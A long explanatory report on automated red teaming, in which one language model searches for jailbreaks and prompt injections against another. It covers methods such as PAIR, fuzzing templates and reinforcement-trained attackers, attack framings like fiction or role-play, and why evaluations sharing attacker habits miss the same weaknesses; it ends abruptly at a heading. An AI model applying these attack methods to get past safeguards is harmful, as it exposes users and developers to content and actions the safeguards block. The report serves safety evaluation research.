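# Risks of using language models to optimize attacks on other language models

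## How one language model searches for attacks on another

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, this mostly means looking for inputs that make the model misbehave. People did this by hand at first. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a second language model instead. They sampled half a million questions from it, put them to a chatbot, and used a trained classifier to detect offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. The method is appealing mainly because it produces far more test questions than a team of people would write.

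In 2023 researchers began letting the attacking model learn from its failures as it went. By December 2025 OpenAI was training an attacker by trial and error against its own browser agent. In 2026 it scaled up the idea by training an attacker called GPT-Red against many defending models at once (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). According to *Value Probes* (2026), automated auditing agents now look for broader misconduct as well as harmful answers.

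### One turn of the search

The attacker model writes candidate attacks, the target model replies to them, and a judge decides whether each reply counts as a success. The judge can be another language model, a small trained classifier or a fixed rule, such as a check for a social security number in the reply. Some systems, like the one in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), add a goal generator that lists the misbehaviours the attacker should try to elicit.

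In a harmless, invented example, a grocer has instructed the chatbot on its website to talk only about soup, and the attacker's goal is to get a cake recipe out of it. The attacker first asks for a recipe directly. The chatbot declines, and the judge, which checks the reply for a cake recipe, gives it a score of 1 out of 10. The attacker receives the message, the refusal and the score as input for its next attempt. It then writes a short story about a soup cook who bakes for a birthday, and asks the chatbot to fill in what she does in the kitchen. The reply mentions flour, eggs and an oven but no quantities, and the judge scores it 5. In the next version, the attacker asks for the cook's shopping list.

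The attacking model writes an attack, tries it on the target model, gets a score for the result, and uses that score to write the next attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) fits most successful attacks on language models into this kind of loop, including those that people work out by hand.

Suppose the bot also stops following the soup rule whenever someone writes to it in Finnish. The attacker could write in Finnish, but it started with stories because it tends to write them when told to be crafty, and the rising scores then kept it writing them. An attacker prior is how likely an attacker is to write each kind of attack before it gets any feedback. A blind spot is a weakness that an evaluation is very unlikely to find, like the Finnish one.

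### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

Most of the research concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's. According to Nasr and colleagues, jailbreaks usually concern content that is harmful to the public, while injections harm a particular user, for example by getting the model to delete the user's files or leak their data.

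"Prompt injection" on its own usually means planted text, but usage varies somewhat. Wallace and colleagues would call planted text an *indirect* prompt injection and the soup example a *direct* one, because in that example a user overrides the operator's instructions. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also treats jailbreaks as direct prompt injections.

The standard measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of single attempts that work or the share of test cases in which at least one of a stated number of attempts works. These two versions give very different numbers for the same attacks. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to plant prompt injections for GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model. The attacker succeeded on 18.3% of single attempts, and in 45.0% of test cases within ten attempts.

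If every attempt had the same independent 18.3% chance of success, ten attempts would break about 87% of the cases. Only 45% broke, so the successes are concentrated in some cases. We can't tell from the rate alone whether the target is secure in the remaining 55% or whether this particular attacker lacks a suitable attack.

A success rate doesn't measure how many kinds of attack an attacker can find. An attacker with a single trick that always works scores 100%. Technique coverage, the share of known kinds of attack for which an attacker found at least one working example, would distinguish that attacker from one with many working tricks, but someone has to list the kinds first.

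### Four ways to build the search

The simplest design prompts an ordinary chat model to act as the attacker, with no extra training. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard example, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The attacker's instructions state the goal and suggest an approach. The attacker writes a candidate prompt and notes how it improves on the last one. The target answers without seeing any earlier turns, and the judge returns yes or no on whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the attacker tries again with the prompt, reply and verdict added to its conversation history. PAIR normally runs thirty of these conversations in parallel, with up to three turns each, so it uses at most ninety queries per goal.

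PAIR's instructions shape its attacks from the start. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions, built on role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. PAIR found 88 jailbreaks against Vicuna-13B, an open model of the time, and the role-play version alone found 82. Each version ran separately, so the other two may have succeeded on many of the same goals. In another comparison, removing the worked examples from the instructions cut the success rate from 93% to 76%, and the researchers thought the attacks were blunter.

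Success also varied with the attacker model. Mixtral, an open model, succeeded on 88% of the goals, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training held it back and that it had more trouble with the required output format. These rates are old and don't measure the strength of current models. A less dated finding is that most successes came on the first or second query, so the feedback had little chance to correct a poor start. The judge also affects the search. The one they chose rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human experts recognised, and a search discards any working attack that its judge misses.

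Prompted attackers remain in use. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used one in a tree search, where the attacker develops several lines of attack and a scorer guides which ones it pursues. The researchers switched to a newer attacker model between rounds. They warn that their comparison of Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1, therefore compares pairs of target and attacker rather than the target models alone.

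*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing, an old way of finding software bugs by feeding a program mutated inputs. The researchers collected 77 human-written jailbreak templates, each with a slot for a forbidden question. On every turn, the search picks a template from the pool, has ChatGPT alter it, fills the slot, sends the result to the target and keeps the new template if the judge reports a success. ChatGPT is the mutation operator, meaning that it turns existing candidates into new ones, and it can be given five instructions: write something new in the same style, cross two templates, add an opening, shorten, or rephrase. The judge is a small classifier trained on 7,700 replies that the researchers labelled by hand.

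The results of a search like this depend heavily on the templates it starts from. On 46 questions for which every human-written template had failed against the model Llama-2, GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46 when it started from the five best templates, and on 21 when it started from templates that had never worked. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the new templates often share expressions or structures, and that unfamiliar patterns of attack are hard to find this way. One model also does all the rewriting, so its phrasing presumably influences every new template.

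Selection can thin the pool out further. One rule they tried gives each template the score

r + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r is the template's average success so far, n is how often the search has picked it, N is the number of turns and c is a constant. The square root favours neglected templates. An early winner can still outscore them, though, and the search then goes on breeding from one lineage. Their remedy reduces the reward for long lineages and sometimes goes back to an earlier ancestor. The best template it produced worked on 60% of the questions, against 55% under the formula above and 37% when the search picked at random. Backing winners pays, in other words, and anyone who cares only about the success rate has a reason to do it. Rainbow Teaming, a later system, makes variety part of the objective.

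Reinforcement learning uses the judge's verdict as a reward and adjusts the attacker's weights so that rewarded attacks become more likely. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used this method to raise the share of questions that drew an offensive reply from 3.7% to over 40%, but by then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible had worked, so training made the attacker repeat it. In this report, narrowing means such a loss of variety under optimization. The researchers had expected it and had added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but this run used the weakest penalty they tested. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied, and as hard for the chatbot, as those that paid human adversaries had written.

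Many current systems compare attacks within a group. The attacker writes K candidates for one goal, and training moves it towards the ones that did better than the rest. If all K fail there is nothing to compare, and the same is true if all K succeed. Where s is the chance that a single candidate works, a group teaches the attacker something with probability

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With eight candidates, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83% when s, the chance that any one candidate succeeds, is one in five, and less than 1% when s is one in a thousand. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the starting attacker, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, so it received no reward and learned nothing.

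The researchers got around this by training the attacker against the weaker GPT-5-nano first, then Luna, then Terra. The choice of first target made a large difference. After training against GPT-5-nano and then Luna, the attacker broke Luna in 87.5% of test cases within ten attempts, compared with 1.4% when it started with GPT-4o-mini instead. An attacker trained this way keeps the habits of the model it was built from, along with whatever it learned from its targets. Training can't directly strengthen a kind of attack that the attacker never writes, because that attack never earns a reward.

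In the newest design, a coding agent edits the program that produces the attacks. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), developed at Microsoft, the agent reads a breakdown of the last run, guesses why the score changed, edits the program and runs it again. The system keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the old version. Attack success, decided by majority vote of three judge models, makes up 60% of the score. The rest rewards attacks that differ from one another and from recent ones, and that work across several categories of harm and several targets.

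The starting program contains nine known techniques. Gautam and colleagues tested how much the freedom to rewrite it helped by running three versions of the agent for thirty cycles each against GPT-4.1. Late in the run, the agent that could only change numerical settings averaged 46% success, the one that could also add new written templates averaged 64%, and the one that could edit anything averaged 79%.

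Even with a larger space to search, the agent still favors certain kinds of attack. The unrestricted agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, invented eight ways of building attacks by combining techniques from the original nine. Seven of the eight disguise the request as an institution's paperwork. GPT-4.1 may be especially vulnerable to official documents, or Claude may tend to write them, and a test with one agent and one target can't show which. Other models write the individual prompts, so their tendencies also affect the attacks. *Claudini* (2026) takes a related approach, in which agents write optimization algorithms that then find the attack.

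### Hardening a model and vouching for it

Developers use the attacks these searches find for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. If the search misses a weakness, the model simply keeps it. A more awkward problem is that the model can overfit to the attacks it was trained on. Wallace and colleagues warn that this happens quickly when attack data is limited, and that the model stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

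The other use is to provide evidence that the model is safe. A developer runs the attacker and reports a low success rate, and someone relies on that number when deciding whether to release the model or let it read their email. NIST describes evaluations as an input to such decisions, and cautions that they may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find. A missed weakness does more damage in this use, because the failure to find it is counted as evidence of safety. Perez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that when no test case causes harm, that is evidence of low risk only on the distribution of cases tested.

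Weak tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods tuned to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, which marks off trusted text with special symbols, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded about 1% of the time and a tuned search more than 95%. Many of the original tests had used fixed lists of old attacks or generic methods on small budgets, so the results are evidence about weak testing in general. They do not show that language-model attackers in particular tend to miss the same attacks.

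Using the same attacker to train a model and to measure its robustness can hide weaknesses that the attacker doesn't look for. OpenAI used GPT-Red for both purposes with GPT-5.6, but also tested the model with attacks written by people. Suppose a grocer has a bot that should only give out soup recipes. He trains it on a thousand attacks from an attacker that tells stories, then tests it with only that attacker. The attacker's success rate drops to zero, but the bot still gives out cake recipes in Finnish. An outside auditor with a different attacker might catch this, unless that attacker also relies on stories.

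The first question is whether the attacker's prior biases which weaknesses a search finds. If it does, the second is whether evaluations that rely on similar attackers miss the same weaknesses more often than they would if their misses were independent.

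## Why a search can inherit its attacker's habits, and when evaluations miss the same things

An attacker prior amounts to a probability distribution over kinds of attack. Say that each attempt has probability p of being a working attack of one particular kind. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them miss that kind is

(1 − p)^n

With 200 attempts this comes to about 2% when p is 0.02, and about 96% when p is 0.0002.

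The chance p that a single attempt produces a successful attack of a given kind is how often the attacker writes that kind of attack multiplied by how often it works. Suppose the grocer's soup chatbot gives out cake recipes in response to one story in 25 and to every message in Finnish. If the attacker writes a story on half its attempts and writes in Finnish once in 5,000, p is 0.02 for stories and 0.0002 for Finnish. An evaluation of 200 attempts will almost certainly find the weakness to stories and almost certainly miss the weakness to Finnish, even though the second is far more serious and a customer writing in Finnish would trigger it with one message. Reducing the chance of missing it to 2% would take about 20,000 attempts.

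### What feedback can correct

The formula treats every attempt as a fresh draw from the same distribution, but a search loop is designed so that each result changes what the attacker writes next. This can make up for a poor prior. If the judge gives partial credit, the attacker can gradually move towards a kind of attack it would hardly ever have written at the start. One lucky success can also be enough, since reinforcement learning may make a rare kind of attack common after a few updates.

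If adding a few Finnish words to an English message does nothing, neither route leads to Finnish, because the attacker has no partial success to build on. Until the first full success, p stays near its starting value. Refusals can steer the attacker away from a kind of attack that keeps failing, but they don't show which untried kind would work, so the attacker chooses using its prior. Yin and colleagues' small attacker was stuck in this way because it never beat GPT-5.6-Luna and so never learned anything from it.

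Feedback can also make a miss more likely. Suppose flattery works on the chatbot too, and each attempt from the attacker's usual mix has a 2% chance of discovering this. Then 200 independent attempts would miss it only 2% of the time. But if stories succeed early and the attacker spends 180 of its attempts on more stories, only 20 remain for the usual mix, and the chance of missing flattery rises to 67%. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, cite a real example of this trade-off from tests of the red-teaming system ASPIRE. A search that only exploited what it had already found had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

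### Leaving out a kind of attack

Someone attacking a model needs only one technique that works, so a model is as robust as its weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis use this to show which way an incomplete evaluation errs. Let C be the set of all kinds of attack and S the kinds that the evaluation includes. Let R(c) be the target's survival rate against a best-effort attacker who may use only kind c. Then

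min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C

Leaving out kinds of attack can make a chatbot's worst case look better than it is, but never worse, because every tested kind is also in the full set. If the chatbot survives 90% of attacks that use stories, 80% of those that use flattery and none of those written in Finnish, an evaluation with only stories and flattery puts its worst-case survival rate at 80% when it is really zero. Adding more stories won't lower that estimate. The size of the error depends on how badly the chatbot does against the missing kind.

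An attacker can also neglect a kind of attack available to it. Damianakis and Psounis quote a Google DeepMind result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios, with 150 attempts allowed. When the attacker could use only one technique, in which planted text imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in 36%. The general attacker should have done about as well if it had concentrated on that technique. The broader search apparently didn't exhaust it, though this is one technique on one model.

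### Programs that failed together

A developer worried that one evaluation missed something can commission another with a different attacker. If each misses half of the weaknesses and their misses are independent, only a quarter will escape both. Engineers of safety-critical software took a similar approach decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. The promised gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

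In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project among themselves. Every program first had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the screening wouldn't filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

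The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected under independence, based on the paper's test statistic. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Shared teachers don't explain this, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. For instance, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those. In a questionnaire, the programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

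Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered only one small program, written mostly by students with little work experience, and Knight and Leveson said in it that N-version programming might still be useful. Their data support that. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that groups of three programs taking a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

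### Why working separately isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why programs written separately would fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers, real or hypothetical, whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

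E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative. So the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, they fail together more often than they would if they were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because tails on one coin makes the second condition more likely. The gap is much larger when the target failure rate is very low. For one hypothetical population of programs, five versions would bring the chance of system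 failure below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when the calculation allows for varying difficulty.

That model draws every programmer from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for the other. With methods A and B, the chance of a joint failure becomes

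E[θA θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Joint failures can in principle be rarer than under independence, but only if the covariance is negative, meaning that each method tends to succeed where the other tends to fail.

### Two evaluations of the same target

The same formulas work for evaluations if x is a weakness in the target and θ(x) is the chance that the evaluation misses it. Suppose an evaluation misses half of all weaknesses with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9, so that it misses 50% overall. If a second evaluation also misses 50%, independently of the first, both miss 25%. If it has the same profile as the first, both miss (0.1² + 0.9²) / 2, or 41%. If it has the opposite profile, both miss 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. These second evaluations would look the same to anyone who only counted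 the weaknesses each one found.

Running more evaluations of the same sort helps little. Five with the same profile would together still miss 30% of the weaknesses, compared with 3% if their misses were independent. An attacker doesn't have to be very unusual to produce this profile. With 200 independent attempts, a miss chance of 0.1 corresponds to a per-attempt success chance p of about 0.011, and a miss chance of 0.9 to a p of about 0.0005. Those differ by a factor of about 22, far less than the factor of 100 between stories and Finnish.

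The difference matters even more if the developer repairs the model between evaluations. In a model with 100 weaknesses, the first evaluation finds 50, and the developer fixes all of them without creating new ones. Of the 50 left, about 45 belong to the half that this evaluation tends to miss. A second evaluation with the same profile will find about nine of the remaining 50, and one with the opposite profile will find about 41. A developer who ran the one with the same profile might see the count fall from 50 to nine and conclude that the model had few weaknesses left, even though about 41 remained undetected.

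Littlewood, Popov and colleagues developed this version of the theory for software fault detection in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000). Their data came from two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by checking the code, and 36 by testing the program. On one program, two rounds of checking would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected, and two rounds of testing would leave 32.9%. One round of each would leave 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. The methods tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the checkers missed.

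On the other program, the mixture would miss 19.9%, which is again better than repeating either method but slightly worse than the 19.4% expected if their misses were independent. The two methods' misses were mildly correlated here, whereas they offset each other on the first program. So two attackers that complement each other on one target may not do so on another.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two rounds of one method would do as well as two rounds of the other, one round of each does better. Without that condition, mixing the methods can do worse than repeating one. For a hypothetical program with a different balance of faults, they estimate that two rounds of testing would leave 19.2% of faults undetected and the mixture 19.4%, even though the methods' misses were negatively correlated.

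Still, it can be worth accepting a weaker evaluation to get different misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI safety researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are unusual over one that fails less often but at the same time as the rest. In the example with 0.1 and 0.9, suppose a second evaluation misses everything in the half where the first is strong and 40% of the half where the first is weak. On its own it misses 70%, so it is clearly worse than the first. But the two together miss 23%, compared with 41% for two copies of the first.

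### From programmers to language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by language models, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the programs passed the initial screening. On a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Mixing agents didn't eliminate shared failures. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and each failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. A common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

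Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style. If attacks behave like code in this respect, rewording an attacker model's instructions will do much less to reduce shared failures than using a different model.

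*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the argument to software that generative models build, defend and test, and warns of defects that no stage is likely to detect. This resembles the situation of a developer who uses similar attackers to train and evaluate a model. The argument is still by analogy, since the experiments behind it measured mistakes in programs, not missed attacks.

Several assumptions that hold for code may fail for attacks. Attempts by one attacker are often near-copies of each other, so 200 attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The value of p also differs between test cases, which raises the average miss rate for the same reason that varying difficulty does in Eckhardt and Lee's model. This variation would explain why Yin and colleagues' attacker broke far fewer test cases in ten attempts than its single-attempt success rate implied.

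The theory also assumes that the two evaluations are connected only by the difficulty of what they are looking for. Knight and Leveson's students didn't confer, but language models learn from overlapping text and sometimes from one another's output. Using attackers from different companies may not solve this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that labelling models as coming from different organisations doesn't make them independent. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) find that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Evaluations can also be linked by a shared judge. If it fails to recognise some kind of success, both will miss it, however different their attackers are.

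Weaknesses in a language model are also less predictable than faults in a program. A faulty program usually fails on the same input every time, while a chatbot may refuse a request once and grant it on the next try. Training the chatbot to resist one kind of attack can change how it responds to others, so its weaknesses can't always be fixed separately.

### What someone would have to measure

Difficulty is easier to estimate for language models than for software. Estimating how hard a single input is for software would take many independent teams writing the same program, whereas an attacker model can easily be run again. An experimenter could fix one target and one list of weaknesses, run each attacker many times on the same budget, and record how often it misses each weakness. The covariance between two attackers' miss rates would then show whether both miss the same weakness more or less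 often than they would if their misses were independent.

Compiling the list of weaknesses is difficult because planted weaknesses may not resemble real ones, and a list pooled from earlier attacks leaves out any that nobody has found. Grouping weaknesses into broad kinds makes the work manageable but can make repeating the same evaluation look more effective than it is. When Littlewood and colleagues sorted the faults from both railway programs into just two classes, their estimate of what two rounds of the same checking method would miss fell from 24.4% to 20.7%, because the classes hid differences between individual faults. The estimate for one round of each method barely changed.

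Comparing attackers two at a time isn't enough if a developer relies on many of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) used the correlations between pairs of models to predict that all 67 models would fail on 2.3% of a set of mathematics problems. They all failed on 5.2%, though that was only 17 of 330 problems.

Even a clear excess of shared misses could have two causes: the attackers may have the same habits, or the weakness may be hard for anyone to find. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) addresses a similar problem among language models that act as judges. It estimates each task's difficulty from the failure rate of the other models, then counts only the joint failures beyond what that difficulty would produce. Among attackers, this correction could remove the effect of shared habits along with that of difficulty. If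 hardly any language model tries writing in Finnish, a weakness to Finnish will look hard to find, and the models' shared habit will be mistaken for a property of the target. Telling the two causes apart requires attackers with different habits, most obviously people.

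## Experiments that train an attacker and track the variety of its attacks

Reinforcement learning can lead an attacker to repeat whatever worked first, as when Perez and colleagues' attacker put the word "invisible" into most of its questions. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the most common of the methods that compare attacks within a group. The Microsoft researchers used it to train Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to get harmful answers out of GPT-4.1. The attacker's success rate on requests it hadn't trained on rose from 23% to 79%, but attackers trained this way presented almost every request as research for a thriller or a crime novel.

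The researchers tried two existing remedies, both of which keep a model's choice of each next word from becoming too predictable. One adds a bonus for unpredictability, and the other rebalances the training signal. They trained three attackers for 200 steps, one with each remedy and one with neither, and had each write eight attacks per request. They measured variety with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The bonus raised the average distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered the success rate from 84% to 73%. The rebalancing changed neither figure. The attacker trained with the bonus used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but it still hid each request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario, so less predictable wording evidently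 doesn't produce different strategies. A slightly stronger bonus made the attacker's text incoherent.

These comparisons are all between trained attackers, so they don't show how much variety the training removed. The attacker's instructions also described a strategy, and part of its reward depended on following that strategy, which may explain some of the similarity among its attacks.

### How much variety survives training

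Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect while avoiding both problems. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, but its instructions contained no strategies or examples, and its reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. For each of 96 harmful requests from a public list, the attacker wrote 16 attacks, the defender answered them, and a classifier decided which had succeeded. After every two attacker updates, Tava trained the defender to prefer a short refusal over each of its harmful answers. Tava ran this procedure with three random seeds, using 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates per run.

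After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. Let d(b, u) be the average embedding distance between the attacks on request b after u updates. Attack diversity retention is then

ADR(u) = Σ d(b, u) / Σ d(b, 0)

where both sums run over the requests with at least two usable attacks before and after training. A value of 1 means that the attacks on a request differ from one another as much as the untrained attacker's did, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. Against the grocer's soup chatbot, for example, an untrained attacker might try a story, some flattery and a rhyme to get the cake recipe. If the trained attacker writes three stories about cooks, its attacks lie closer together and retention falls.

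Retention ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. With eight attempts, it succeeded on every request. Success rates alone would have shown only that the attacker kept improving.

Variety fell late, and in two of the runs it first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value. Tava had decided in advance to count variety as reduced only if the whole 95% confidence interval for retention was below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. No run met this criterion after round 4 or round 8, but all three did after round 12. A shorter experiment could easily have led to the conclusion that the attacker kept its variety.

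Tava also used an automated labeller to sort the successful attacks into seven kinds. Only 20 of the untrained attackers' attacks succeeded, and 13 of those asked for the content in another form, such as a summary or a translation. In the last three updates, this kind made up 16% of 5,616 successes, while requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical rose from none of the successes to 63%. The runs still differed at the last update, when hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another.

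### Where the narrowing comes from

A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), considered six possible causes of the fall in measured variety. The defender might have learned to refuse most attacks, leaving only a few that worked. Some attacks might have worked better than others from the start, regardless of training. The reward might have kept making past successes more common. Each update used at most 512 of the 1,536 attacks, so the sample might have been skewed. A few very large updates might have left the attacker producing only a narrow range of attacks. Or the measure might have fallen for a reason unrelated to variety, such as longer attacks.

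To test these explanations, Tava trained three attackers from the same starting point for 24 updates. The first faced a defender that also trained, as before. The second faced a frozen defender. The third learned at half the usual rate against a defender that also trained.

| Tava's run | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | The same, adjusted for length | Attacks that succeeded after 24 updates |
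|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender also trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 0.57 | 67% |
| Attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 0.84 | 53% |

Training the defender delayed the drop in the attacker's variety by about six updates compared with freezing it, but both runs ended with about the same variety. If the attacker had narrowed because the defender kept closing off its options, freezing the defender should have preserved variety. The defender was trained fairly lightly, with about 12 small steps per update, and one that learned faster might have made more difference.

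Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, are more optimistic about training both sides. They had one model play attacker and defender in turn, and its attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, whose attacks settled into a few patterns. Damianakis and Psounis note that the attacks of OpenAI's GPT-Red also became less varied when it faced a single defender. But Tava's runs would have led to the same conclusion as Liu and colleagues' if they had been stopped after 12 updates. The advantage Liu and colleagues found may last longer, since they used a different training method and both roles learned continuously, but Tava's result is a reason to check.

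Tava found little support for the technical explanations of the narrowing. The attacks sampled for each update were as varied as the full set. Halving the learning rate eliminated the very large early updates, but the variety of the attacker's attacks still fell by almost 30%. Variety declined more slowly in this run partly because the attacker learned more slowly. After 12 updates, only 16% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 50% and 61% in the other runs. Tava leaves open the possibility that large early updates made the narrowing start sooner, because the run with the largest ones narrowed first.

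That leaves the reward and the differences in how well attacks work. From the first update on, the average distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the average distance between all attacks. A reward that depends only on success therefore draws the attacker towards a narrower set of attacks from the beginning.

Attacks that resembled earlier successes also did better. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request from the previous round. During the first 12 updates, the new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if that earlier attack had succeeded. The advantage was the same with a frozen defender, and it didn't noticeably shrink after a defender update.

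The simplest explanation is that the defender's weaknesses persist. If a story about a cook got through last time, a similar story will probably get through again. But the classifier might also overrate the kind of answer that such stories produce, or the attacker might have become better at writing the stories it had practised. Tava's records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but testing the same attacks on another defender and having people check the classifier's verdicts would help.

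### How one framing takes over

Each attack's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of 16 attacks on a request succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If 12 of the 16 succeed, each success gets about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. As the attacker improves, training therefore shifts from reinforcing successful attacks to mostly suppressing failed ones.

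Tava's records for the run in which both sides trained fit this pattern. Between updates 9 and 14, attacks with the most common four-word opening had a positive average weight. From update 17, their average weight was near zero, while that of attacks with other openings was clearly negative. The most common opening appeared in 7–16% of all attacks in updates 7–11 and in 83–88% in the last four updates.

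A modest advantage in success rate is enough for one opening to dominate. In updates 7 to 12, attacks with the common opening succeeded 35% of the time, and other attacks succeeded 21% of the time. If, as a simplification, each update reproduced attacks in proportion to their success, the odds of the common opening would grow by a factor of 5/3 with each update. Its share would rise from 10% to 59% after five updates and 95% after ten.

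In the last six updates, attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the common one. The attacker was dropping useful attacks because others worked slightly better, which is a problem for someone who wants a long list of the defender's weaknesses.

Tava calls this sequence a proposal. Nobody measured whether an update made a given successful attack more likely, or changed the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped. In the three earlier runs, a kind of attack that was overrepresented among the successes didn't reliably become more common at the next update (the correlations were 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). The correlations were higher in the new runs, between 0.30 and 0.65.

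### How solid the measurements are

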